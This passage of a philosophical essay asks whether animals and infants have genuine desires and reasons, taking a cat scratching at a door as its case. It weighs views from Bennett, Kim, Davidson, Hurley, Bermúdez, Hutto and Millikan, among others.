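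The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, on Bennett's view, a creature with only one way of catching flies could not be trying to catch them. Bennett accepts this for a creature that makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus. But a creature that makes the same movement in response to many different clues meets his condition for having a goal. So a baby whose only method is to pull the cloth could still have a goal, if she pulls in response to various kinds of evidence that pulling will bring the toy.

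Even a true generalisation about a creature's goal may explain nothing. Suppose Joe knows about forty cities with a ward system and hates all of them and no other cities, but hates each for a separate reason. The pattern is a coincidence, so it gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next city with a ward system. A cat's ways of getting indoors could form a coincidental pattern too. According to Bennett, the pattern would be more than a coincidence if evolution had preserved the mechanisms behind it because they led to the outcome, or if the animal could learn which methods work. If scratching stops working and the cat tries the window instead, we have some reason to expect her to find other ways in that we have not yet seen.

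Bennett doubts that the question of whether desires are causes is definite enough to be worth asking, and he prefers to leave causation out of his account. But his cat could have only a set of separate habits, each acquired because it once got her indoors, and Goldie would say that such a cat's desires are honorific. Bennett mentions that most of an animal's responses switch on or off with its alertness, sexual satiety or blood-sugar level, but he sets these switches aside for simplicity. They matter a good deal if we combine his condition with Woodward's test. If the cat has only separate habits, each one should survive a bad experience in the kitchen until that habit itself leads to another bad experience. If a desire to be in the kitchen causes all of these behaviours, she should scratch, mew and follow people less that same evening, while the rest of her behaviour stays the same. It would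 be hard to explain that result without a state directed at being in the kitchen.

### Whether neurons leave the desire anything to do

Even if the cat passes this test, a sceptic may say that nerve cells moved her paw, and that a complete account of those cells would never mention a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* discusses how something mental could be a cause by virtue of being mental. Hutto, in *Presumptuous Naturalism*, sets out the best-known form of this worry, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument. If the desire depends on a neural state but is not identical with it, and the neural state is enough to produce the movement, then the desire seems to be a redundant second cause. Kim's solution is to define the desire by its causal role and identify it with whatever neural state plays that role, which leaves only one cause.

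Even if the cat's desire is part of an event that causes the scratching, the desire itself may not contribute to it. Hutto illustrates this with an example from Ted Honderich. Someone puts green French pears on a scale, and the pointer moves to the two-pound mark. Putting the pears there moves the pointer, but their colour and origin make no difference.

We can find out which properties are causes by changing one at a time. If we replace the green pears with yellow ones of the same weight, the scale's hand returns to the same mark, but if we use heavier pears, it doesn't. If changing the cat's desire changes her scratching, her desire is a cause of it, as the pears' weight is a cause of the reading. Eronen concludes that psychological and neural causes can coexist, because behaviour depends on both. Sometimes the less detailed cause is more informative. In the philosopher Stephen Yablo's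 example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. It would have pecked at a crimson one too, so "because the triangle was red" explains more about its pecking than "because it was scarlet". The cat's desire to be indoors may likewise involve somewhat different patterns of neural firing on different evenings.

Opponents object that Woodward's test requires us to hold everything else fixed, and we can't hold the cat's neurons fixed while we change what she wants. But we also can't hold the weight of each pear fixed while we change their total weight, and nobody concludes that the total weight fails to move the hand. We only have to hold rival causes fixed, and the neural state that makes up the desire is not a rival to it. Philosophers still disagree about whether replies of this kind succeed. Woodward discusses the problem in *Mental Causation and Neural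 Mechanisms* (2008) and *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument* (2014).

The exclusion argument would not help Goldie even if it were sound. Neurons cause the behaviour of the woman at the door too, so her desire to get in would be no more a cause than the cat's.

### Explanations that don't name a producing cause

Hutto thinks the exclusion problem arises from a mistake about what we mean by everyday explanations of action. Kim assumes that when we explain an action by a desire, we mean that the desire generated the movement in a continuous process. Hutto argues that philosophers have read this meaning into everyday explanations. He says we should look at how people use the word "want", not at their opinions about how minds work, even though many would agree, if asked, that their desires produce their movements mechanically. We ask for someone's reasons mainly when he has done something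 unexpected, and a good answer makes sense of his behaviour by mentioning whatever is relevant, such as his mood, character or larger projects.

Hutto tests this view against Davidson's argument that reasons must be causes. Suppose Hutto has promised his wife to wash the dishes before five. A friend then phones to say he is coming to tea at four, and the cups are at the bottom of the pile. Hutto washes up because of the friend, not the promise. Davidson would say that only a causal "because" can separate the reason Hutto acted on from the reason he merely had. Hutto accepts this distinction but denies that we have to explain it by a property that mechanically produces the action.

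Hutto points to an alternative that Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed, without committing himself to it. We can explain why a glass broke by saying that it was fragile. Some feature of its structure caused the break, but its fragility ensured that it had such a feature. Jackson and Pettit call this a programme explanation. A desire might explain an action in the same way, by ensuring that some state is present that causes the action. Kim replies that this makes the desire merely informative, and that we mean more than that when we say "she winced because she felt a sudden pain". Hutto answers that Kim is assuming the point in dispute.

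If Hutto is right, the owner can truthfully say that the cat scratches because it wants to come in, without claiming that its desire is a state that mechanically produces the scratching. This answers Goldie if his complaint is that her remark names no such state, because she never claimed that it did. It also removes the contrast Goldie needs, since the woman who rings the bell isn't naming such a state either.

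But a cause need not produce its effect in Kim's sense. Kim says that production is stronger than dependence, and Woodward's test requires only dependence. Hutto's example passes the test, because if he had not cared about his friend's visit, he could have left the washing-up until half past four. When the owner says the cat is scratching because it wants to be indoors, she implies at least this kind of dependence. If the cat would have scratched just as hard without that wish, out of habit alone, then she has not told her guest why it is scratching, and Goldie is right about that evening.

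## Whether desires require language or reasoning

To run an experiment that changes what the cat wants, we must assume that she wants something and that we can say roughly what it is. Davidson came to reject this assumption, arguing in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that only creatures with a language have beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes. If he was right, the cat has no desires, so no desire causes her to scratch. His argument also covers young babies. According to the summary of "Rational Animals" on PhilArchive, neither a week-old infant nor a snail is a rational creature, although the infant will probably become one.

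### A dog barking up the wrong tree

Davidson discusses a story that the American philosopher Norman Malcolm told to show that dogs think. A dog chases the neighbour's cat towards an oak, but at the last moment the cat swerves and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this and runs on to the oak, where it rears up, paws at the trunk and barks into the branches. Malcolm expected anyone watching to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

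The example is persuasive because the dog is wrong about where the cat is. There is no cat in the oak, so we can't explain the barking as a response to one there. To explain it, we seem to need some state of the dog that represents the cat as being in the oak.

Davidson's case against this conclusion, and against animal desires, has four parts:

1. Nothing settles exactly what the dog believes about the cat or the tree.
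2. A belief about a tree depends on many other beliefs about trees, which the dog does not have.
3. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and it has that concept only if it has a language.
4. A creature without beliefs has no desires.

### Which tree the dog has in mind

When we report what someone believes, it matters how we describe the things the belief is about. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, illustrates this with a dog, Fido, who wags his tail when his owner gets home. We say Fido believes that his owner is home. If his owner is also the President of the United States, it sounds absurd to say Fido believes that the President is home, yet this would explain the wagging equally well. We could ask a person which description matched their belief. Similarly, Malcolm's oak might be the oldest tree in sight, and nothing the dog does at the foot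 of the tree shows whether he thinks of it that way.

This difficulty applies directly to desires. If the kitchen is the warmest room in the house, the cat's scratching doesn't show whether she wants to be in the kitchen or in the warmest room.

Stephen Stich developed a similar worry in "Do Animals Have Beliefs?" (1979). We say that a dog believes there is a bone buried in the garden. But the dog knows nothing about skeletons and might treat a convincing plastic bone the same way, so it seems wrong to credit it with our concept of a bone, and no other word of ours fits better. Stich found it hard to deny that dogs have beliefs and desires, because these explain what dogs do so naturally, but also hard to accept that a dog has a belief if nobody can say what it believes.

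Rowlands and Monsó, in *Animals as Reflexive Thinkers*, reply that this confuses the question of whether animals have beliefs with the question of which beliefs they have. Our failure to find the right words for the dog's belief may show only that our words fit our own concepts. Stich's later account of attribution makes this explanation more plausible. Butterfill, in *Two kinds of purposive action*, quotes him as saying that we measure others "not against an idealized standard but against ourselves". A dog could match us poorly and still have beliefs.

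We can also narrow down what an animal wants by experiment, because descriptions that fit the same thing today may fit different things tomorrow. When Fido's owner leaves office, Fido will presumably go on wagging his tail at him and ignore the new President. If the cat's owner puts a heater in the hall, she can see whether the cat settles there or walks past it to the kitchen. Some pairs of descriptions will always fit the same thing, and then there may be no fact about which one the animal has in mind. But the animal can still have a vague desire, just as a man can want something sweet without wanting cake or chocolate in particular.

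### Beliefs that depend on other beliefs

Davidson's more ambitious argument is that a belief depends on a network of other beliefs. Rowlands and Monsó quote him asking whether a dog can believe that something is a tree, since it would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. Davidson conceded that there is no fixed list, but he thought that without many such beliefs we would have no reason to call any belief a belief about a tree. The same argument would apply to the cat's desire to be in the kitchen if she has no idea what kitchens are for.

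Rowlands and Monsó answer with a well-known thought experiment about a planet exactly like Earth, except that its rivers are filled with another liquid, which they call retaw, that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst as well. If we say that a woman there drinks because she believes water will quench her thirst, we are strictly wrong, since she has never come across water. But we are much closer to the truth than if we said she believes water is poisonous.

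Rowlands and Monsó treat the dog in the same way, using a squirrel in place of Malcolm's cat. Perhaps the dog thinks of the squirrel only as something to chase. In that case, when we say the dog believes that the squirrel is in the tree, its own thought is something like "the chaseable thing is up there". Rowlands and Monsó allow us to explain the barking with our own sentence on two conditions. If our sentence is true, the dog's thought must be true as well, and this must hold because squirrels are reliably chaseable for that dog. When both conditions are met, they say that our sentence "tracks" the dog's thought, and that it can do so even if we never find out what that thought is.

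Whatever makes our sentence true must also make the dog's thought true, but the reverse need not hold. A rabbit up the tree would make the dog's thought true and our sentence false, so someone who took our sentence literally might expect the dog to ignore rabbits. For desires, we would have to replace truth with satisfaction, so that whatever satisfies the desire we attribute to the cat must also satisfy her own. "She wants to be in the kitchen" meets this condition if being in the kitchen gives her the warm place she is after, although a warm shed might do as well.

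Rowlands and Monsó admit that such attributions are useful and enlightening but not strictly true. This differs from Goldie's "honorific", despite the apparent similarity, because Goldie objected that nothing in the animal corresponds to the attribution, while Rowlands and Monsó think we are describing something real in words that are too rich.

### The argument from surprise

If belief requires the concept of belief, as Davidson argued, then a creature without that concept can't have even vague beliefs. His example is a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find no coin. Davidson held that to be surprised, the man must be aware of the contrast between his old belief and his new one, so he must believe that the old one was false. That is a belief about a belief, which requires the concept of belief. Davidson thought that anyone who has a belief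 like the one about the coin must be capable of surprise, and so must have the concept of belief.

Rowlands and Monsó describe a dog called Hugo who goes out of the back door at night, as usual, and finds a large bullfrog on the patio. He freezes and stares at it for about thirty seconds. They think Hugo is surprised, but find it implausible that he is comparing two of his beliefs. On their account, he only needs to expect the patio to be much as it always is, and to have some mechanism that registers a mismatch between this expectation and what he sees. He is then aware of the patio, which his belief is about, without being aware of the belief itself. They accuse Davidson of confusing these two kinds of awareness, and think philosophers often explain a mental state by adding an unnecessary thought about that state.

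Davidson distinguished being startled from being surprised, so he could say that Hugo was only startled. But if Hugo came in to find no bowl in the usual corner, and stopped and searched for it, "startled" would be the wrong word, because absences don't startle anyone. If we let Davidson reserve "surprise" for people who notice that they were wrong, it is no longer obvious that every creature with beliefs must be capable of surprise. Some might stop believing one thing and start believing another without noticing that they were wrong.

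Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, objects that the argument uses "the concept of belief" in more than one sense. The phrase could mean the ability to grasp that someone else has a false belief, which psychologists test in children. Hurley describes a version of the test that needs no words. An adult sees which of two boxes a reward goes into and leaves the room, and somebody swaps the boxes. The adult then comes back and points to the wrong one. Children over five generally choose the other box, but children under four generally follow the adult's advice. If having beliefs required this ability, many three-year-olds who can tell us what they think would have no beliefs. The phrase could instead mean only a sense that the world is independent of oneself, but it is far from clear that this needs language. Roskies concludes that the premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning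 between them, in which case the conclusion does not follow.

Davidson had another reason for bringing in language. When a child learns the word "table", her response has many causes, including the table, the light from it and the stimulation of her nerves. According to Couto, Davidson held that the child's thought is about the table because her teacher is also responding to it, and the two are responding to each other. He saw no grounds for singling out one cause as what the thought is about unless she shared that cause with someone else. But Malcolm's dog gives us some grounds, because it barks at where the cat would be and would stop if someone showed it the cat in the maple, even though the light and nerve signals would be quite different there.

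Couto thinks that most readers have mistaken Davidson's conclusion. On her reading, he meant to show only that we can never confirm that animals think, not that they don't. The owner's remark about her cat would then be unjustified rather than false. Roskies replies that evidence need not be conclusive to be good. A doctor is right to count a rash as evidence of Lyme disease, even though some people have one without the other. She also points out that Davidson would attribute beliefs to a person who said nothing.

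### From beliefs to desires

The argument from surprise applies only to beliefs. The man can discover that his belief about the coin was false, but a desire is never false. A cat who fails to get in has an unsatisfied desire, and she can go on scratching without thinking about that desire. To extend his argument to desires, Davidson relied on the further claim that propositional attitudes come as a set. A woman who wants to get in must have some beliefs about what it is to be inside and how to get there, or her desire would not lead her to do one thing rather than another.

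Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, accepts that animals may have no states that should be called beliefs, but thinks that many animals are agents. She notes that we naturally describe them with words like "see", "want" and "try to get". We might say that a cockerel crosses the farmyard because it has seen a dog through the gate, wants shade, or is trying to get nearer to the hens. None of these verbs needs a that-clause, and "want" and "try" do not readily take one.

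Grammar is weak evidence, since we also say that a farmer expects rain, and his expectation is surely a belief. But the cockerel example suggests a better reply to Davidson. A want does need another state to connect it to the world, but seeing may be enough. A cockerel that wants shade and sees some on the far side of the yard has what it needs to set off in the right direction. If seeing is enough, then wanting, seeing and trying form a simpler set of their own.

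According to Steward, an agent can move at least some parts of its body, has some kind of subjective point of view, has at least simple states such as wanting and perceiving, and settles for itself some of the details of how its body moves. Hunger may send a cockerel looking for food, but nothing fixes its exact path in advance. She contrasts the cockerel with the paramecium, a single-celled creature that can look purposeful under a microscope. Its movement through the water follows a few simple equations, so Steward sees no need to explain that movement by wants.

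She admits she has not proved that any animal passes her test. Her fourth mark is also stricter than she needs to answer Goldie. Even if the state of the cockerel's nerves had determined every step in advance, it could still be true that the bird would have stayed put if it had not wanted shade.

Language surely makes some desires possible. *Donald Davidson*, a set of university notes on "Rational Animals", cites Wittgenstein's remark that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not to beat it tomorrow. A cat can hardly want to come in next Tuesday, or want her owner to stop misjudging her, but she doesn't need desires like these to scratch at a door.

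### Hurley's islands of practical rationality

If animals can have desires, do they also have reasons? Hurley argues that they can have reasons of their own even if there are subjects they can't reason about. She sets two requirements for having reasons, which she calls holism and normativity.

She uses "holism" to mean that what a creature does depends on its ends and its perceptions together, so that it can use different means to the same end and the same means to different ends. Some learned behaviour lacks this flexibility. An animal that has learned to approach the place where food arrives will keep approaching it even if the experimenter withholds the food whenever it does so, which shows that it is not approaching in order to get the food. A cat shows more of this flexibility if it tries the window when the door is bolted and also scratches at a cupboard to get at the tuna.

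Normativity requires that the creature can make mistakes. If a thermostat keeps a room at 60 degrees when we wanted 68, nothing about the thermostat makes it true that it is aiming at 68 and failing rather than aiming at 60 and succeeding. Similarly, if Malcolm's dog is after the cat, it is at the wrong tree, but if it only wants to bark at an oak, it has made no mistake. Hurley thinks the difference depends partly on internal facts about how complex and flexible the animal's control over its behaviour is, and partly on external facts about the functions evolution has given that behaviour. She concedes that she has no knockdown argument. But the same problem arises for people. If someone reasons correctly about who outranks whom and then makes the corresponding error about quantities of fruit, he may have broken a general rule or been following a narrower one all along, and his having concepts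 and a language doesn't settle which.

A creature can meet both requirements in one kind of situation and not in another. Hurley calls the areas where it succeeds "islands of practical rationality", and one of her examples is a chimpanzee called Sheba. When Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, the psychologist Sarah Boysen gave that dish to another chimpanzee and gave Sheba the other. Sheba would have got more sweets by pointing to the smaller amount, but she pointed to the larger amount well above chance. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned to use. Without further training, Sheba started choosing the smaller numeral, and so got more sweets. When Boysen brought back the real sweets, Sheba pointed to the larger amount again.

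Perhaps Sheba knew what to do all along but couldn't stop herself reaching towards a big pile of sweets. Young children have similar trouble. In one experiment, children could see which of two boxes held chocolate, but got it only if they pointed to the empty one. Children under three kept pointing to the chocolate. Three-year-olds did better when they pointed with an arrow on a dial instead of a finger, though not on the first attempt. Hurley thinks the symbols did more for Sheba than help her restrain herself. In a later experiment, Boysen offered five chimpanzees a choice between real sweets in one dish and a numeral in the other. The sweets should have been especially hard to resist, since a numeral is no temptation, but three of the five did as well as when both dishes held numerals.

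On either explanation, the same animal chose sensibly in one setting and badly in another that called for the same choice. Human adults are also inconsistent. Hurley describes a test in which people see four cards, marked D, F, 3 and 7, and have to check the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. They should turn over the D and the 7, but at least nine in ten choose wrongly. They do much better when a rule of the same form is about who is entitled to a benefit and they are looking for cheats.

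### Bermúdez on reasoning without words

In *Thinking without Words* (2003), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that creatures without language have thoughts with definite contents and can draw simple inferences. He identifies what an animal believes by asking what would have to be true for the actions caused by that belief to satisfy the animal's desires. Pawing at the oak could help the dog get the cat only if the cat were up the oak, so the dog believes the cat is up there. This method requires us to find out separately what the dog wants, for example by seeing what makes it stop pawing.

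Bermúdez also distinguishes between two ways of choosing. An animal facing a rival may simply see it as something to fight or something to flee, and act on that perception. Another animal may choose an action because it represents what the action will bring about. Bermúdez counts only the second kind of choice as a decision in the full sense, and thinks that some animals make such decisions.

An ancient story associated with the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus illustrates the kind of inference Bermúdez has in mind. A hunting dog comes to a place where three roads meet. It sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to have reasoned that its quarry took one of the three roads, but neither of the first two. A person reasoning this way would use "or" and "not" to combine and reject whole thoughts. Bermúdez believes that an animal without language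 cannot think about thoughts, so he looks for substitutes for "or" and "not". The dog might represent its quarry as absent from a road, instead of representing a thought as false, and it might grasp that absence from one place goes with presence in another. But the dog may not have reasoned at all. Each road without a scent could simply have strengthened its expectation that the quarry was on the remaining road.

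Bermúdez agrees with Davidson that a dog can't have the concept of belief, but denies that it needs that concept to have beliefs. Hutto objects that Bermúdez still attributes to animals' thoughts the kind of content that sentences have.

### Whether a reason is a fact

Glock argues that reasons are facts and that an animal can act in light of the facts as it sees them. A man asked why he is taking an umbrella will answer that it is raining, not that he believes it is raining, because the rain is what makes the umbrella a good idea. If a reason were instead a belief paired with a desire, the dispute about whether animals have beliefs would also threaten the claim that they have reasons.

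Keil, in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, replies that the man would not say "because it is raining" unless he believed it. He leaves out the belief because it is obvious. A fact cannot move someone who has not noticed it, which is why Glock has to add "as it sees them". Those words matter for Malcolm's dog, because the cat is not up the oak. The dog can only be acting on how things seem to it, which is very close to the belief that Glock hoped to do without. Keil concludes that sensible versions of the two theories hardly differ.

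In Keil's view, something is a reason only once someone treats it as counting for or against an action. People do this when they ask one another for reasons and give them. Animals don't, so they can't see their own behaviour in the light of facts, though we may. Glock wrote that what matters is a capacity, such as the ability to justify one's beliefs and actions, rather than conscious reasoning. Keil replies that no animal has that ability.

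Keil seems right that calling reasons facts does not make them easier for animals to act on. But his standard concerns what an agent can do with a reason, and it doesn't settle what causes behaviour. He separates the two when he explains Davidson's view that the occurrence of an attitude causes the action, while its content makes the action reasonable. Keil also doubts that there is a sharp line, at least in children, between acting for a reason and not doing so. He asks on what day "Little Hanjo" first did something for a reason, and thinks there is no fact of the matter.

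### Acting with and without awareness of reasons

On Butterfill's view, the two sides could both be right, but about different actions. When we see the last bus about to leave, we run. We may be running to reach it before it goes, or so that the driver will see us and wait, but we may not have thought about which. Running is a sensible way to achieve our purpose, but we do not run because we find it sensible. At other times we act partly because we see what makes the action reasonable. Butterfill calls the first kind of action "information-based but unreflective" and reserves "done for reasons" for the second.

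He thinks the two call for different explanations. Suppose Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up. There may be several reasons to do this, such as that she likes lilies or that she likes getting flowers of any kind. Philosophers whom Butterfill calls Mentalists say that Ashwin's state of mind determines which of these is the reason he acted on. Those he calls Teleologists say that it depends on how such actions normally work. On their view, if buying lilies cheers people up because they like lilies, then Sarah's liking them is Ashwin's reason, whether or not he has thought about it.

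The Teleologist's explanation fits the cat's behaviour. Scratching normally gets her in because somebody hears it, so one reason she scratches is that somebody is within earshot, though she may never have considered whether anyone is. Butterfill uses experiments with rats to show that creatures can act with a purpose even if they cannot think about their reasons.

Butterfill uses an example to show that people sometimes do more than this. Tom is driving Ayesha and wants to impress her. He overtakes recklessly, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. His action has a purpose but is irrational by his own standards. The Teleologist can't explain this, because on that account the reasons for an action are conditions that help it succeed, so they always favour it. Only someone with a view of his own reasons can fail to live up to them as Tom does.

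The explanation that Butterfill offers for animals has a gap, because it assumes that the agent has a certain purpose rather than establishing it, and then shows why the action suits that purpose. If we doubt that the cat has any purpose in scratching, it will not help to learn that scratching is a good way of getting in.

### Two ways of answering Goldie

The argument reconstructed from Goldie's charge depends on the assumptions that the cat does no practical reasoning and that a desire needs such reasoning to produce behaviour.

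Bermúdez thinks that some animals do practical reasoning. On his view, an animal that chooses an action because it represents the consequences is working out what to do from what it wants and believes, even if it can't put this into words or think about its own beliefs. Hurley can agree, if fitting means to ends within a single domain (an "island") counts as reasoning. If Goldie insisted that practical reasoning must range freely over every subject, Hurley could concede that animals don't do it and still hold that they act for reasons, because she thinks that acting for a reason doesn't require such general reasoning.

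Butterfill and Steward can accept that the cat does no practical reasoning and deny that this matters. Butterfill holds that the cat can act on a purpose without being aware of her reasons. Steward treats wanting and trying as the basis of agency, and thinks the richer psychology of belief developed from it. Glock's view is similar, since he counts pursuing a goal as acting for a reason, even without conscious reasoning. Of these philosophers, Keil gives a defender of Goldie the most support, but only for the narrower claim that animals don't have reasons.

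Goldie cannot easily draw on Davidson's argument, because if it worked, the cat would have no desire at all, and so no idle desire. The argument would also imply that a ten-month-old who reaches for a toy doesn't want it.

The two answers to Goldie need different evidence. To test whether the cat reasons, we might bolt the door for the first time and see whether she goes straight to an open window she has never used. The experiment with the frightening dog in the kitchen could show that her desire helps to cause her scratching even if she has never reasoned.

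## Goals without propositional content

If the cat scratched less after meeting the dog in the kitchen, we could conclude that her scratching depended on some state of hers. We would not know whether that state had a content that the words "that she be indoors" could express, and perhaps no cat has a state with such a content. The owner might still be right about what the cat wants. Philosophers disagree about whether the owner would then be right because of how the whole animal behaves, because of the history of some state inside her, or just because we predict her behaviour well by treating her as wanting to come in.

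### Hutto's intentional attitudes

Hutto (2008) distinguishes intentional attitudes from propositional attitudes in *Folk psychological narratives*. A baby who looks at a toy, leans towards it and stretches out her hand has an intentional attitude to the toy. "Intentional" here has the philosophical meaning that she is directed at the toy, not that she is acting on purpose. Hutto thinks this directedness belongs primarily to the whole organism as it deals with its surroundings, and only in special cases to a state inside its head. He holds that propositional attitudes come with language.

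The distinction depends on a demanding notion of content. According to *Folk Psychological Narratives* (2010), a review of Hutto's book of the same title, Hutto uses "content" to mean a way of grasping a state of affairs that lets an organism represent it, and reason about it, truly or falsely. A content also presents its object in a particular way. In *Basic social cognition without mindreading* (2015), Hutto imagines an experimenter who thinks of a ball in a box as the soft toy used a dozen times in these trials. A report of only which object she has in mind is extensional, so it stays true if we describe the same ball differently. If we also report how she thinks of the ball, the report is intensional (with an "s"), and changing the description can make it false.

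Hutto holds that we can describe an infant's directedness in purely extensional terms. If the toy on the cloth is also her brother's birthday present, the baby wants her brother's birthday present, and there is no further question about which description she has in mind. This removes the difficulty about Fido, who wags his tail at a man who is both his owner and the President, because Fido's attitude is to the man, however we describe him.

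Bermúdez, by contrast, credits animals with thoughts that have definite contents. Hutto's main objection, in the 2010 review, is that Bermúdez has no account of what could carry such thoughts. In a language, words present things in particular ways, and grammar allows one sentence to follow from another. The philosopher Jerry Fodor can say that sentence-like structures in the brain do the same, but Bermúdez wants an alternative to Fodor's theory, and Hutto thinks he fails to supply one. In Hutto's opinion, rats that find their way by landmarks and chimpanzees that use tools don't need contents at all. Hutto suggests that an animal uses images when it responds to something that is not in front of it.

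The suggestion about images weakens Hutto's position, because an image of a warm kitchen can match the kitchen or fail to match it, which is already rather like being true or false. Hutto would also have to explain how a cat gets from an image of the kitchen to the open window, and according to the review, it is unclear whether images can be linked in a roughly logical way. He makes much the same demand of Bermúdez.

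### Learning about reasons from stories

Hutto's "Narrative Practice Hypothesis" is an account of how children learn to explain actions by reasons. Hutto argues that even children who understand that someone can have a false belief may not yet understand what it is to act for a reason, because a reason pairs a belief with a desire. He thinks children normally learn this when adults tell them stories about people who act for reasons and discuss the stories with them.

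One of Hutto's main examples is *Little Red Riding Hood*, in which the character with the most elaborate reasons is the wolf. He puts on the grandmother's nightclothes because he wants to eat the girl and thinks the disguise will fool her. If Hutto is right, many children learn the belief-desire schema partly from talking animals. It would not be surprising if they later applied it to a cat without asking whether anything in the cat has that structure.

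Tollefsen, in *Folk Psychological Narratives*, another review of the book, doubts that children learn about reasons from the stories themselves. Her children's books describe what characters do but hardly ever give their reasons. A parent has to ask the child why Curious George climbed the tree and correct the wrong answers, so the child seems to learn about reasons from the parent. Tollefsen also doubts that most children get as much of this attention as Hutto assumes. These are objections to his account of how we learn to explain actions, and the cat could have an intentional attitude to the kitchen even if they are all correct.

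The complaint that Hutto provides no bridge from intentional to propositional attitudes does apply to the baby. At ten months she reaches for the toy, and at three years she says "I want it". On Hutto's account, she had only a directedness without content at ten months, and by three she also has a state with content. It is natural to think instead that she has learned to express a kind of state she already had. The 2010 review suggests joint attention as something in between, in which a baby and her father look at a toy together and each is aware that the other is looking. Hutto explains joint attention by an ability to shift perspective in imagination and by mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees another do so. The review objects that researchers have found these neurons mainly in macaques, which are not thought capable of joint attention. It concludes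 that Hutto has kept Davidson's sharp division between creatures with language and the rest.

If Hutto is right, "the baby wants the toy" is literally true, as long as it means only that she is directed towards the toy. "The baby desires that she have the toy" is false taken strictly, but harmless as a loose way of saying the same thing. Neither sentence is honorific in Goldie's sense of a title with nothing behind it, although Hutto doesn't identify a separate inner state that produces the reaching.

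"The cat wants to come in" is harder to fit into the account, because it mentions an outcome rather than an object. The kitchen exists, but the cat is not in it yet. When a cat paws at a bird on a television screen, there isn't even a bird. An extensional description has to name something the animal is directed at, and here there is nothing to name. Hutto answers by drawing on the biological function of such responses, an idea he takes from the American philosopher Ruth Millikan.

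### States that both describe and direct

*Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan, 1995) begins with a grocery list. The list is "directive" when a shopper uses it to decide what to buy. If eggs are on the list but not in the bag, the mistake is in the bag. The list is "descriptive" when someone else uses it as a record of what the shopper bought, and then the mistake is in the list. Millikan thinks some simple states are directive and descriptive at once. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways.

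What such a state describes or directs depends on its proper function. Roughly, the proper function of a type of thing is whatever earlier things of that type did that explains why such things still exist. A thing can have a proper function that it seldom performs. The blink reflex, for example, may usually go off when nothing threatens the eye. Millikan explains error in the same way: a representation is wrong when it fails to do, or cannot properly do, what things of its type are for.

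On Millikan's account, a cat's desire to be in this particular kitchen can have a function of this kind even though none of the cat's ancestors had that desire. She compares such desires to a chameleon's colours. A chameleon may take on a pattern of colours that no chameleon has had before, and the pattern still has the function of hiding it, because the colour-changing mechanism is for hiding the animal. In the same way, a mechanism that forms desires can give a function to a desire nobody has had before, such as a desire to climb Mount Everest backwards.

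Her definitions, slightly simplified, are:

A state is directive if it has the proper function of guiding the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about a certain outcome. A state is descriptive of a condition if the mechanisms that use it, when it guides them in the proper way, can perform their own functions as designed only if that condition holds.

A hen's food call fits both definitions. Its function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it directs them to come and eat. It can do this only if there is food where the hen is calling, so it also describes the food as being there. Millikan thinks it reasonable to assume that the call makes the chicks run to the food directly, without their forming a belief about the food, consulting their desire to eat, and drawing a conclusion.

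### How a bee dance can be wrong

The honeybee's dance is another of Millikan's examples. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances on the comb. The angle of her run varies with the direction of the nectar relative to the sun, and the duration of the run varies with the distance. Other bees follow her movements and then fly out. Millikan holds that the dance represents both where the nectar is and where to go. Her theory gives this result in four steps:

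1. In the past, dances varied with the position of nectar, and bees that responded to them reached nectar often enough to benefit the colony.
2. This success helps to explain why bees still dance, and why other bees still respond.
3. The function of today's dance is therefore to send bees to the place that corresponds to its angle and duration. That is what it directs.
4. The dance can feed the colony in this way only if there is nectar at that place. That is what it describes.

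Suppose that a farmer mows the clover while the forager is flying home. The forager dances as usual, and the other bees fly to a bare field. Nothing has gone wrong inside any of the bees, but the dance has misrepresented the field, because there is no nectar at the place that corresponds to the dance. The dance would still have been about nectar if the farmer had mown every field in the district and no dance that day had led to any. If instead the clover is still standing but a strong wind blows the bees off course, the dance described the field correctly, and the bees failed to do what it directed.

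Some evidence indicates that a bee has a mental map of its surroundings, and that the dance makes it mark the nectar on this map. Millikan thinks this makes little difference, because if the bee only ever uses the mark to fly to that spot, the mark also both describes where the nectar is and directs the bee there.

Hutto accepts that bee dances have a function but denies that they have content. The 2010 review explains that he replaces Millikan's representations with natural signs, which he calls "local indexical guides". Bees have to be sensitive to the relations between the sun, the hive and the nectar and respond in the right way, but Hutto thinks they can do both without the dance conveying any information about the field. He allows that a guide can mislead, so he can agree with Millikan that the bees at the mown field have gone wrong, and even about why, and deny only that the dance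 was false.

It is hard to see how any discovery about bees could settle whether their dance has content. Hutto reserves the word "content" for what can take part in reasoning, and Millikan agrees that the bees do not reason with the dance. Both think the dance has a purpose that the bees can fail to achieve, which is what we need to say that a creature without language has a goal and has failed to reach it.

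A more serious worry for Millikan is that biological functions may be too vague to fix a goal. The state that guides a frog's tongue towards a fly might represent a fly, food, or a particular protein. Millikan (2021), in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, rules out a small dark speck, because specks as such do nothing to help a frog survive, but she admits that there is no principled way to choose among the remaining answers. She thinks this vagueness doesn't spread, whereas on Davidson's picture uncertainty about what one belief means would spread to all the beliefs connected with it. Similarly, even if we cannot say whether the cat wants the kitchen or the warmth, we can still be sure that she doesn't want to damage the door, since damage to the door has played no part in keeping the scratching going.

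### Whether these states are desires

Suppose the sight of the closed door leads straight to scratching, as the hen's call leads straight to running. Then the cat may have a state whose function is to get her indoors, and it may produce the scratching without any practical reasoning. Goldie's opponents could cite this state as a cause, but Millikan would not call it a desire. She holds that a desire is purely directive, so it cannot produce action until practical inference combines it with a description of the facts. She expects beliefs and desires to have evolved later than the simpler states, because an animal has to be more sophisticated to represent a goal that it does not yet know how to reach.

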